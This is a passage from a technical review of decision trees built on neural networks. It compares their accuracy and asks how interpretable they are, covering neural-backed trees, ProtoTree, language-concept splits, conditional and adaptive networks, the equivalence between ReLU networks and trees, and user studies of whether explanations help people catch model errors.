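The flat layer picks car, which has the highest score. The tree compares the averages, 2.0 for the animals and 0.8 for the vehicles, and gives the animal branch a probability of 0.77. Cat gets 0.55 of that branch, for a total of 0.42. Car gets 0.97 of the vehicle branch, but that branch has a probability of only 0.23, so car's total is 0.22 and the tree picks cat.

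The truck's score decides this case. If it were 1.0 instead of −1.0, the vehicles would average 1.8 and the tree would pick the car, at 0.37 against 0.30 for the cat. In the flat layer, changing the truck's score could not reverse the order of cat and car. In the tree, an image that looks like a car but nothing like a truck counts as weak evidence for a vehicle. This makes sense only if the network has learned something that cars and trucks share.

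Ordinary training gives it little reason to. Cross-entropy separates the class vectors from one another, but it does nothing to make their averages useful. Wan and colleagues therefore train the network again with a second term, the tree supervision loss:

L = β · cross-entropy(flat layer) + ω · cross-entropy(tree)

The second cross-entropy uses the tree's class probabilities. Its weight ω starts at zero because the class vectors are meaningless early in training. ω then rises steadily to 0.5 on the smaller data sets and 5 on the larger ones, while β falls.

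Suppose the image in the example shows a car. The flat loss would lower the truck's score slightly, since truck is a wrong answer. The tree loss would raise it, because a higher truck score raises the vehicle average and gives the correct branch more probability. The network therefore learns what vehicles have in common from pictures of cars.

### Accuracy, with and without the tree

Earlier trees on deep networks had usually lost accuracy on data sets with many classes. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the neural-backed tree reached 77.09% accuracy with a ResNet18 backbone, a standard convolutional network, compared with 75.92% for the plain network. A dNDF that Wan and colleagues trained on the same backbone reached 67.18%, and their own tree reached 61.93% without the tree supervision loss. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a tree on a stronger backbone reached 76.60%, compared with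 77.23% for the network alone. These 2020 results showed that a tree with one leaf per class could nearly match its network even on a data set with many classes.

The gain over the plain network comes mostly from the loss. After training with the tree supervision loss, one can ignore the tree and use the flat layer as usual:

| Data and backbone | Plain network | Flat layer after tree loss | Tree |
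|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.87% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 67.72% |

Making the prediction with the tree adds about a tenth of a point of accuracy on CIFAR-100 but loses up to 2.3 points on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. So the tree can slightly reduce accuracy compared with the best use of the same network.

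The choice of hierarchy also affects accuracy. *NBDT* compares the clustered tree with one taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by category. The WordNet tree is easier to name, but it reached 74.08% on CIFAR-100, three points less than the clustered tree. WordNet groups birds with cats because both are animals, whereas a picture of a bird often looks more like a picture of a plane, with sky all around.

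### Putting a name on a group of classes

Wan and colleagues name each inner node of the clustered tree by looking up the classes below it in WordNet and taking the narrowest category that contains them all. A node above cat and dog is named "mammal", although "animal" and "living thing" would also fit.

WordNet can name a node well only if the network groups classes as WordNet does. In the CIFAR-100 tree, some nodes seem to group classes by shape or background instead. Pencils and wires are both cylindrical, and fish and boats both appear in water, but WordNet's narrowest category for either pair is something like "object". *NBDT* acknowledges this limitation and leaves better naming to later work.

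Even a name that fits every class below a node is a guess about what the split does. A split that separates six animals from four vehicles might respond to fur, to wheels or to the color of the background. Wan and colleagues propose testing the name on classes that the network has never seen. One states a hypothesis, such as "animal or vehicle", collects pictures of new animals and vehicles, runs them through the split, and counts how many go the right way. If few do, one tries another hypothesis. (Each new attempt should use new pictures, or a wrong name may eventually fit by chance.)

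They ran this test by giving TinyImageNet pictures to a tree trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For the plain network, they checked whether the predicted class belonged to the right group.

| Decision | Unseen classes | Plain network | Split in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental or other vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
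| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The top row is the fairest comparison, because every CIFAR-10 class is either an animal or a vehicle. In the other rows, the plain network can also answer with a class from neither group, such as labeling a wolf as a frog. The split has only two options, so guessing would be right half the time. The gain of almost nine points in the top row is good evidence that training with the tree loss teaches the network something general about animals and vehicles. But the split sends a quarter of the new pictures the wrong way, so "animal or vehicle" is only an approximate description of it.

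Some individual classes show where the WordNet names fail to describe the tree's splits. The tree classified 88% of seashore pictures as vehicles, mostly ships, though the pictures contained no vehicles. Wan and colleagues conclude that it was relying on the water. It also classified 90% of teddy bears as animals, most often dogs, presumably because of their color and texture. "Blue background" and "furry" might be better names for these splits.

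The certainty of each split can also help identify ambiguous pictures. Wan and colleagues searched ImageNet for pictures on which one split was very uncertain and another very certain. About half of these pictures contained two objects that could each have supplied the label. When they searched instead for pictures on which the plain network was uncertain between its top two classes, the results did not show this kind of ambiguity.

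### Hierarchies that change

A second training run might not find the same named hierarchy, which matters because such a hierarchy looks like a discovery about the subject. The constant-leaf tree of Li and colleagues, for example, lost its recognizable groups when it was trained from a different random start. They think their training method forces classes together whether or not they are alike. They also point out that the test on unseen classes requires a group with a name. An elephant is a suitable test for "animal", but nobody can choose test pictures for a group they can't describe.

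Their trees formed groups while learning the leaves, whereas a neural-backed tree takes its groups from a trained network, so the result may not apply to neural-backed trees. But these trees also vary. On CIFAR-10, the tree from a WideResNet with 97.62% accuracy separated all the animals from all the vehicles, while the tree from a small ResNet with 93.64% accuracy grouped frog, cat and airplane together. *NBDT* attributes this to the difference in accuracy and suggests that better networks yield more sensible trees, which would mean that accuracy and interpretability improve together. That is plausible, but a comparison of two networks is weak evidence.

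You can't tell from accuracy alone whether a hierarchy makes sense. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) built trees over the same classes in three ways and trained the same kind of classifier on each. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.82% with a random tree, 91.00% with the *NBDT* method, and 92.26% with the paper's own clustering of image features. With so few classes, a meaningless tree does nearly as well as a meaningful one. The difference was much larger on TinyImageNet, where accuracy was 60.35% with the random tree and 70.84% with the *NBDT* method.

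An unstable tree still describes its own model accurately, because the model multiplies those branch probabilities. But the instability is evidence against reading the hierarchy as a fact about animals or vehicles, and retraining the model may also change its explanation.

### Splits that look for part of a picture

A class hierarchy shows which classes lie on each side of a split, but not what in an image sends it to that side. ProtoTree, an image classifier by Nauta and colleagues, addresses this more directly. Each split has a prototype that represents a small part of an object, and tests whether that part appears anywhere in the image. For example, the tree classifies a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye as a scarlet tanager.

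The backbone converts an image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, 256 of them in the bird model. A prototype is another list of the same length. The split finds the patch z closest to its prototype p and sends the image right with probability

P(right) = exp(−‖z − p‖)

A perfect match gives 1, a distance of 0.1 gives 0.90, a distance of 0.69 gives 0.5, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. Going right means the part is present, and going left means it is absent. Only the closest patch counts, so the part can be anywhere in the picture.

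Gradient descent trains the prototypes and the backbone together. Nauta and colleagues updated the constant leaves with a rule adapted from the dNDF, but applied it after each batch instead of in a separate pass, which roughly halved the training time. Learning the leaves by backpropagation gave worse results, as Li and colleagues also found.

After training, a prototype is a list of numbers that a person can't view as an image. Nauta and colleagues therefore search all the training images for the patch whose numbers are closest, and replace the prototype with that patch. The tree then displays the corresponding piece of the photograph. Because of the replacement, the tree routes new images by their distance from the patch it displays, rather than from a prototype that only resembles it. In the bird model, the replacement moved the prototypes by an average distance of only 0.002, and accuracy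 stayed at 82.2%.

Pruning makes the tree small enough to print. The bird tree starts with nine levels and 511 prototypes. By the end of training, most leaves either concentrate their probability on one species or spread it almost evenly over all 200. Nauta and colleagues remove every leaf that gives no species more than 1%, along with the splits that become unnecessary. This removed 60.5% of the prototypes for birds and 90.5% for cars, and lowered accuracy by less than 0.02 points.

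They compared the result with ProtoPNet, the earlier model without a tree, and with networks that use no prototypes.

| Model | Birds | Cars | Prototypes for birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 2,000 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 86.6% | 202 |
| Five ProtoTrees, averaged | 87.2% | 91.5% | 1,008 |
| Best network without prototypes | 87.5% | 93.8% | – |

ProtoTree may have beaten ProtoPNet partly because of its backbone, which was larger and, for birds, already trained on photographs of plants and animals. The five-tree version is nearly as accurate as the best bird network, but its explanations involve up to 45 prototypes on five paths. Averaging the trees also causes the same difficulty as in a dNDF.

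### Leaves, sky and unclear patches

Some prototypes showed the background. In one tree, a split used a green leaf to distinguish the gray catbird from the black tern, which usually appears against sky or water in the training photographs. In another case, a photograph of a white-breasted nuthatch reached its leaf node by matching a dark tail, a contrasting eye, a white chest, a blue-gray wing and a patch of sky.

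Li and colleagues found such prototypes in their own experiments and object that these prototypes tie classes to irrelevant information. Nauta and colleagues reply that the tree is working as intended, since it reveals a bias the model has learned. They suggest that a person could replace a bad prototype with a better patch. Their reply is convincing as far as interpretability goes, because someone who sees the leaf can say what the split decides and predict that a catbird photographed against the sky may be misclassified. An ordinary network might use the same shortcut without showing it.

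A more serious problem arises when a person can't tell what a patch means. A patch with a gray wing might stand for the color, the feather pattern or the outline. Nauta and colleagues report that it was not always clear why the model scored an image as similar to a prototype. They propose labeling each prototype with the property that matters most, or showing a group of similar patches instead of one.

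Prototypes near the root were sometimes the least meaningful. At the root, one patch has to divide all 200 species into two sets, and few body parts do that neatly. These splits also appear in the most explanations, because every image passes through the root.

Li and colleagues also argue that a single patch can't represent all the distinguishing features of a class. This objection applies better to ProtoPNet, which has ten prototypes for each class, than to ProtoTree, whose prototypes belong to splits. ProtoTree identifies a species by a combination of parts that are present or absent.

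### The vision-transformer version

Kim, Ko and Nam (2022), in *ViT-NeT*, put a similar tree on a vision transformer, a network that relates every patch of an image to every other patch. Its splits also look for the patch nearest to a prototype, but they score it differently:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance, ε is a constant that prevents division by zero, and the model limits the result to between 0 and 1. If ε is tiny, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69 and a squared distance of 4 gives 0.22.

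Two other changes make the path less informative. Each branch contains a small transformer module that alters the features, so a split deep in the tree compares its prototype with patches that earlier branches have changed. Each leaf is also an expert that computes its output from the features that reach it and from an average of the backbone's features for the whole image. A leaf could therefore classify the bird from that average, regardless of how well the prototypes above it matched. Kim and colleagues nevertheless present the model as both accurate and interpretable.

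Later papers have criticized both ProtoTree and ViT-NeT. *ProtoPFormer* (2022) criticizes ViT-NeT for using the transformer only to extract features and relying on an added tree with many parameters for interpretability. *ViTree* (2024) argues that soft routing in both models destroys the clarity of a single path, and proposes a tree that follows one path and selects actual image patches. The objection to soft routing matters little for ProtoTree, because hard routing gave the same prediction as averaging on 98.7% of the bird images. It is stronger for ViT-NeT, where even a single path ends at an expert.

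### Splits written in words

Language models can describe any group of classes, including those for which WordNet has no category. Wang and Paschke build their trees with CLIP, a network trained to place a picture near the phrases that describe it. They cluster the classes by their average image features, and a language model names each group. The language model also generates phrases for visual concepts, such as "pointed ears", and a selection procedure gives each split the few that best separate the classes. The split then takes a weighted sum of how close the image is to each phrase. These phrases are therefore part of the calculation, unlike WordNet names, which someone adds afterwards.

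In one example, the tree used "facial markings" and "fur texture" to send a cat to the animal branch, then "whisker pads" and "pointed ears" to separate it from frogs, birds and deer. A flat model with the same kind of concepts also used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify the same cat. Below the root, the tree can't use those concepts for this cat because they belong to the vehicle branch.

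Making the splits use words costs more accuracy than the tree does:

| Data | Flat classifier on CLIP features | Tree without concepts | Tree with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.75% | 94.67% | 92.26% |
| Human actions | 94.52% | 93.73% | 85.44% |
| Birds | 72.40% | 72.14% | 65.79% |

Even then, the words may not be the reason for a decision. If a split has enough phrases, their similarities to an image can carry most of the information in the image's features, whatever the phrases mean. Wang and Paschke tested this by replacing the concepts with random dictionary phrases. On CIFAR-10, the tree's accuracy fell from 91.59% to 76.46%, while a flat model's fell only from 90.93% to 89.20%. The tree is less prone to this problem because each split has few phrases. On TinyImageNet, however, the tree still reached 64.89% with random phrases, only about six points below the 70.79% it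 reached with the chosen ones.

The names can also be wrong. Wang and Paschke show a belted kingfisher that the tree classified correctly through a group named "Songbirds & Passerines", but kingfishers are neither. The concept "orange streaks" was also active, though the bird had none. Wang and Paschke attribute such errors to CLIP, which matches a phrase to the whole picture without locating what the phrase describes. The trees also vary with the version of CLIP and the amount of pruning. Wang and Paschke recommend that people review the trees when they are used in specialized fields.

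A more cautious approach relies on concepts that people have labeled. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) uses 112 such concepts for the 200 bird species. One network predicts the concepts from the picture, and a tree of depth 8 predicts the species from the concepts. When the tree is unsuited to a picture, an ordinary image classifier predicts the species instead, and the reader gets no path through the tree. The combination matched a concept model without a tree while using the tree for 57% of the pictures. For those pictures, the reader can follow a path of at most eight named concepts.

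One can also make splits very readable by writing each as a question for a language model to answer. *ACT* (2025) does this for yes-or-no text classification, improves the wording of each question during training, and reports competitive accuracy. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) applies the idea to images. Its tree for traffic signs begins with the sign's shape, and if the sign is a triangle, the next question is whether it contains an exclamation mark.

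Readable questions don't guarantee correct answers. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury et al., 2026) tested four such trees with GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and Llama 3.2. In all 12 combinations of model and data set, following the tree was less accurate than asking the model for the class directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 76.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.5% to 34.6% on handwritten digits. All three models are now well behind the best, so these figures are historical.

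To find out why, Mesabah and colleagues asked the models the tree's questions twice, once with only the class name and once with only the image. On average, GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions correctly from the name and 79% from the image. It often gave the right answer for a class but the wrong one for a picture of it. Because of hard routing, the trees could not recover from such mistakes. Some answers also didn't match any of the options, but correcting for this raised accuracy by only a few points.

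Questions that split the remaining classes fairly evenly were answered correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for lopsided questions. The link is weak and comes from only four trees, but it suggests a conflict with the usual way of growing a tree, which uses entropy and so favors even splits because they keep paths short. A question that is easy to answer from a picture may single out just one or two classes.

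## The opaque network beneath the tree

In most of the trees described so far, a deep network computes the quantities that the splits use, even when a split has a sensible name. If a tree replaces only the network's last layer, the path through the tree explains how the features lead to the output, but not how the network computes those features from the input.

Li and colleagues treat "full interpretation", from the raw input to the prediction, as a separate requirement. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree and the HME meet it because their splits act on the raw inputs. Deep neural decision forests, neural-backed trees, ProtoTree and ViT-NeT do not, because the network beneath the tree remains unexplained. That network can be nearly the whole model. In the neural-backed tree for CIFAR-100, the underlying WideResNet has about 36.5 million weights, and the tree replaces only the last layer, which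 has about 64,000 of them, or 0.2%.

Li and colleagues' constant-leaf tree for CIFAR-10 became much more accurate when they fed it feature maps from the middle of another network instead of raw pixels, which shows how much the lower layers contribute.

### A path that the class scores already contain

The objection is especially serious for neural-backed trees, whose inner nodes only average the flat layer's class scores. Anyone with those scores can work out the whole path without seeing the image or its features. On CIFAR-10, two pictures with the same ten scores therefore get the same path and the same probabilities, even if one shows a dog and the other a teddy bear.

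A path such as "animal, mammal, dog" can still be a convenient summary of the scores, because it shows whether they were close between two different kinds of thing or between two closely related classes. But it doesn't explain why the dog score was high, which is usually what people asking for an explanation want to know. Li and colleagues find it unsurprising that a neural-backed tree nearly matches its network's accuracy, since the tree changes the network so little.

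### What training with a tree does to the features

One reply is that the tree also shapes the network beneath it during training, as it does in a dNDF. This answers the objection only if training with the tree makes the network's features easier to understand.

*NBDT* provides some evidence that training with the tree supervision loss changes the network's features. On TinyImageNet, the tree was 45.51% accurate after ordinary training and 64.23% after training with this loss. Part of that gain could come from changes to the class vectors in the last layer rather than to the features. The improvement in the flat layer's accuracy is more suggestive, because ordinary training had already fitted that layer to the old features. A direct test would freeze the backbone and retrain only the last layer with the tree loss. If the tree did just as well, the features would not have needed to change.

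Wan and colleagues also searched for the images that best matched the "animal" and "motor vehicle" nodes in networks trained with and without the tree loss. With the loss, the matches included sea animals and trains, neither of which appears in CIFAR-10, while without it they mostly resembled the training classes, such as dogs, cars and boats. This supports the claim that the nodes had become more general, but it concerns the nodes' averages and provides little evidence about individual features.

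Baek, Kim and Kim provide better evidence on individual features in *Towards Discriminative and Interpretable Network* (2017). They applied a tree-style loss to the hidden layers of ordinary image classifiers. They measured how strongly each filter responded to each class and rewarded filters whose responses differed sharply between classes, much as a greedy tree looks for splits that produce pure groups. A second term kept the total response to each class about equal, because training could otherwise satisfy the first term by ignoring some classes.

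They then measured how well the hidden units' responses matched human-labeled concepts. On photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, the average score rose from 0.212 to 0.254 for AlexNet and from 0.272 to 0.316 for VGG-16, two standard convolutional networks. Accuracy also rose, from 78.6% to 83.2% for AlexNet and from 88.8% to 90.5% for VGG-16.

The reply depends on measurements like this, though the gains in interpretability are modest and the finished model contains no tree. Baek and colleagues call it a decision jungle, a tree whose branches can merge again, but every image passes through an ordinary network. They also could not apply the loss to layers with fewer filters than classes, so the earliest layers stayed as they were. A filter that responds only to one breed may still be hard to explain, because it could be detecting the ears, the coat or a sofa in the background.

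### Branching the layers themselves

Another response to the objection is to move the splits down into the network, so that each path computes its own features. Most researchers who did this wanted to save computation.

Ioannou, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Decision Forests, Convolutional Networks and the Models in-Between*, call such models conditional networks and distinguish two kinds of routing. Implicit routing divides a layer's filters into groups, each taking input from only some of the filters in the layer below. With two groups, each filter has half as many inputs, so the layer needs half as many multiplications. Explicit routing adds a small router that weights the branches for each image. The output is the weighted sum of the branches' outputs, so ordinary backpropagation can train the router with the rest of the network. At test time, one can use all the branches or only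 the most heavily weighted ones.

Ioannou and colleagues' main ImageNet model matched the 13.8% top-5 error of VGG11, the network it was based on, with 45% of the computation and 21% of the parameters. Branching accounts for only a small part of the reduction in parameters. They had first changed how VGG11 pools its last feature maps, which removed over 72% of its parameters and lowered the error to 13.3%. Branching then removed some of the remaining parameters and raised the error back to 13.8%.

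This model also makes no decisions for a reader to inspect, because its routing is implicit and every image goes through every group. The explicitly routed models do make decisions. In one, a router chose between two copies of GoogLeNet, one that used less computation and one that processed ten versions of each image. It was nearly as accurate as the second copy, with less than half the computation. The router learned to predict how accurate each copy would be on the image, so its branches separate images by how much computation they need, and this division is unlikely to match any category of object.

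Ioannou and colleagues found some grouping by category in an ordinary VGG network. When they reordered its features according to which classes activated them, three rough blocks appeared, each linking a set of features to a set of related classes. They did not train the branches of their own models to recognize particular things, though they note that branches might learn to do so if that lowered the loss.

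### Splitting or deepening

Conditional networks need a designer or a search procedure to choose where to branch. Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Neural Trees*, make that choice during training. Their tree has small networks at its split nodes, layers of features along its branches, and a linear classifier at each leaf. It starts as a single leaf and grows as follows:

1. Take a leaf and try two additions separately. One splits the leaf in two, and the other adds a layer of features to the branch that leads to it.
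2. Train only the new parts, with the rest of the tree frozen.
3. Keep the addition with the lower loss on held-out data, or neither if the loss is no better than the best so far.
4. When no leaf can improve, train the whole tree together.

The trees use the same loss as a hierarchical mixture of experts, applied to the average of the leaves' predictions. On one GPU, the most accurate of the CIFAR-10 trees trained from scratch took 1.3 hours to grow and 1.5 hours to train all its parts together, while an ordinary convolutional network took 1.1 hours to train. The tree had an error of 8.31%, compared with 8.71% for the network.

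Following one path instead of averaging across paths raised the tree's error only to 8.32%, though Panda and colleagues' later results on sensor data show that this switch can reduce accuracy more. One path used about 1.0 million of the 1.4 million parameters but still needed 243 million of the 254 million arithmetic operations. Most of Tanno and colleagues' trees computed a few layers of features before their main split, which helps explain why following one path reduced the operations so little. These shared layers also raise the last-layer objection again in a milder form, since no decision explains them.

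Tanno and colleagues also grew trees without splits, which are ordinary networks, and trees without feature layers on their branches. The errors show how much each part contributes:

| Data and building blocks | Full tree | No splits | No feature layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest | 1.62% | 3.71% | 5.70% |
| MNIST, largest | 0.64% | 0.74% | 3.18% |
| CIFAR-10, largest | 8.31% | 9.29% | 39.29% |

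The splits helped in every case, and they more than halved the error when the building blocks were very small. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the splits, which are the part of the model that a path describes, contributed little to accuracy. Removing them lowered accuracy by one point, while removing the feature layers lowered it by 31.

In one CIFAR-10 tree, the splits separated natural from man-made objects, and road vehicles from other vehicles. Tanno and colleagues chose this tree as an especially readable example, and they caution that the groups people find natural need not be best for the task. To check that the routing mattered, they took each prediction from the leaf that the image was least likely to reach. This raised the error of one CIFAR-10 tree from 9.34% to 97.52%, which is worse than the 90% expected from guessing. A leaf specialized in vehicles would produce such errors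 because it would label every animal a vehicle.

The leaves had clearly specialized, but their specialization doesn't explain how the splits sort the images. Each split is a small convolutional network, so the tree divides one opaque network into several smaller ones. Li and colleagues describe such decisions as the work of "a small black box".

### Dividing an existing network among branches

*DecisioNet* (Gottlieb and Werman, 2022) converts a standard network into a tree of fixed shape. Each branch has half the original layer's filters after the first split and a quarter after the second.

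Gottlieb and Werman derive the routers' training labels from the original network's mistakes. If the network classifies 12% of cats as dogs and 8% of dogs as cats, the average is 10%, and the distance between the two classes is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Two classes that it never confuses have a distance of 1. Clustering the classes by these distances gives a hierarchy, which assigns every class to a branch at each split. The loss adds the router's squared error on these assignments to the usual classification loss. During training, the router picks a single branch half the time and blends the branches the other half, but the gradient always comes from the blend. At test time, the router always picks a single branch.

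| Data | Model | Accuracy | Change in multiplications | Change in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original network | 87.0% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | One late split | 88.2% | −5.6% | −1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two splits | 86.8% | −42.2% | −23.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two earlier splits | 86.2% | −60.1% | −56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original network | 80.7% | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Two splits | 75.7% | −56.5% | −64.6% |

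The savings in computation are theoretical. Gottlieb and Werman note that common software can't send images in the same batch down different branches, so their program computed every branch and set the unused outputs to zero.

The sensible-looking CIFAR-10 hierarchy separates animals from vehicles, and then cars and trucks from planes and ships. This grouping reflects which classes the original network confused, and the routers learned it because a routing term in the loss trained them to. When Gottlieb and Werman removed that term, the model did no better than chance. In some other runs, the routers' decisions stopped matching their labels while classification kept improving. This was possible because every leaf can predict every class, so an animal sent down the vehicle branch can still be classified correctly. The label "vehicle" therefore describes what the router was trained to do, and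 checking how well it does this requires counting the images that reach the branch.

### When the branches disappear

Li and colleagues report that the collapse of expert trees into a single branch, which they saw in their own experiments, also occurs in SeBoW, a 2021 method that searches for a tree within a much larger network. They confirmed the problem with SeBoW's developers.

They speculate that this happens because nothing in an expert tree gives a split its own function. One ordinary classifier can already do the whole task, and the branches and their probabilities only make training harder.

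That fits DecisioNet's need for routing labels, but Tanno and colleagues' trees are a partial counterexample, because they have expert leaves and still benefit from their splits. This may be because Tanno and colleagues add a split only after it has improved the loss on held-out data, whereas the collapsing trees start large and shrink. Even so, some branches of Tanno and colleagues' trees were barely used by the end of the final training. In one tree, a leaf added during growth ended up receiving 0.09% of the images.

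Collapse could also come from stalled training, which Frosst and Hinton saw at very unbalanced nodes. If this is the cause in expert trees, a branch can fall out of use even though it would have been useful, and Frosst and Hinton's penalty for unbalanced splits might prevent that. But Li and colleagues' single-branch model was their most accurate, which favors their own explanation.

### Every ReLU network is already a tree

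The designs so far add a tree to a network. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that many networks are already equivalent to trees. The proof is simplest for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit performs a yes-or-no test.

Once the answers for one layer are known, the layer is linear. Units that answered "yes" copy their sums, and the others contribute nothing. The sums in the next layer are then

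W_2 D_1 W_1 x

where x is the input, W_1 and W_2 are the weights of the two layers, and D_1 is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each "yes" and a 0 for each "no". (A constant input of 1 takes care of the biases.) Multiplying the three matrices gives one set of effective weights that apply directly to x. The tests in the second layer are therefore oblique splits on the original input, with weights that depend on the earlier answers. Repeating this through all the layers gives a tree with hard routing and a linear formula at each leaf.

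For example, take a network with inputs x and y and three ReLUs:

h_1 = max(0, x − 1), h_2 = max(0, y − 2), h_3 = max(0, h_1 + h_2 − 3)

Its output is 2h_3 + 1. The equivalent tree first tests whether x is above 1, then whether y is above 2. The third test depends on those answers:

| x > 1 | y > 2 | Third test | Output if yes | Output if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | x + y > 6 | 2x + 2y − 11 | 1 |
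| Yes | No | x > 4 | 2x − 7 | 1 |
| No | Yes | y > 5 | 2y − 9 | 1 |
| No | No | −3 > 0 | Never happens | 1 |

With x = 5 and y = 4, the network computes 4, 2 and 3 and outputs 7. In the tree, the same input gets three "yes" answers, and the output is 2·5 + 2·4 − 11 = 7.

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for ReLU networks with a single output. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) extends Aytekin's construction to units with any number of linear pieces, and notes that approximating a smooth function can take many more pieces. Aytekin's claim also covers smooth functions, but the tree then has infinitely many branches at a single unit, which Aytekin concedes may not be useful.

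Three units gave a tree with eight leaves, one of them unreachable. Each further unit doubles the number of leaves, but geometry makes many of them unreachable. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer defines a line in the plane, and n lines can divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions.

| Units in one layer | Leaves before pruning | Most regions possible with two inputs |
|---|---|---|
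| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2,081 |

Pruning helps much less with images. If a layer has at least as many inputs as units, and those inputs can take any value, every combination of answers is generally possible. A layer of 64 units with 784 pixels as input can then have all 1.8 × 10^19 regions, and later layers divide them further. Aytekin also suggests dropping leaves that no training example reaches, but the tree would have no output for some new inputs.

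For very small networks, the tree can be informative. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, of which five remained after Aytekin removed contradictory paths, such as the false branch of a test for x < 0.32 after the tree had already established that x < −1.16. The thresholds are not symmetric around zero, so the network did not learn the function's symmetry. The tree also shows that the network will fail on large inputs, because its output above 1 is 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 14.5 at x = 5 instead of 25.

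The same conversion makes a large network harder to read. A network with 1,000 ReLUs and 784 input pixels becomes a tree in which each full path has 1,000 decisions and up to 784,000 effective weights. The tree is also a longer description of the same function. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves. The network is compact because the tree's leaves share weights, and writing the leaves out separately hides that structure.

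The output of a ReLU network therefore already depends on one exact path through a tree. Nearly every image classifier mentioned so far had this form before anyone added an explicit tree, but that did not make it readable. Tree form helps only when the paths are short and the quantities tested along them mean something to the reader.

### Trees over readable features

Some recent designs build the tree on top of readable quantities. The 2026 bird classifiers described earlier use short phrases or concepts that people have labeled. A model that predicts labeled concepts first is called a concept bottleneck because its output has to pass through those concepts.

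A concept bottleneck still has an opaque network beneath the tree, and nobody can say how that network detects a black wing. But a person can look at the bird and check whether its wing is black, and a researcher can measure the error rate for each concept separately. Neither is possible for "feature 402". The last-layer objection then becomes a question about how reliable the concepts are, which researchers can test. The concepts may turn out to be unreliable, as with the kingfisher whose path relied on orange streaks that the bird didn't have.

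Labels can also guide the features inside an ordinary network. Baek and colleagues' loss works with any labels, and in a face-matching experiment they used the angle of the head. Accuracy was 88.98% for the original network, 88.04% with the loss based on identity alone, and 91.35% with the angle added. They didn't test whether adding the angle made individual filters respond to it in a way that a person could recognize.

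Sparse autoencoders might supply readable features without labels. They rewrite a network's features as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time, in the hope that each entry represents one thing. A tree could split on those entries, but people would have to name each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. These names are guesses, like the WordNet names in a neural-backed tree, and would need the same kind of test on new examples.

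## Whether the tree helps people: user studies

A tree with short paths, constant leaves and well-named splits can still be of no use to the person reading it. One way to test whether it helps is to show people a model's explanations and check whether they can tell when the model has made a sizable mistake. *NBDT* defines an interpretable model by this criterion, which comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). Only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, or 0.7%, included a study with people, according to a keyword-based survey by Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

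### Detecting errors, relying on the model and liking it

A user study can measure whether people catch the model's errors, rely on the model when it is right, and like its explanations. Good results on one measure don't guarantee good results on another. For example, someone who accepts every prediction relies on all the right ones but catches none of the errors, and may still like the explanations. Some studies also test simulatability, which is whether people can work out the model's output for themselves.

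Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some people could see the model's weights and others could not, and the model used either two features or eight. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting their model's output. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely.

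The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual combination of rooms. In the last experiment, the difference disappeared when a message pointed out this combination.

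They did not test decision trees, and they caution that other kinds of model may give different results. Still, their experiments show that people can be good at simulating a model but bad at noticing its mistakes, so a study of one skill can't replace a study of the other.

### One wrong picture in three

*NBDT* reports three surveys on neural-backed trees, all with models trained on CIFAR-10.

In the first, each person saw three pictures and had to find the one the model had misclassified. One version of the survey showed the tree's path with its probabilities, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)", but left out the last decision, which would have revealed the predicted class. The other showed an ordinary network's class probabilities and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected its prediction. People found the error in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and 87 of 600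 with the saliency maps. Wan and colleagues conclude that the tree made people nearly three times better at recognizing mistakes.

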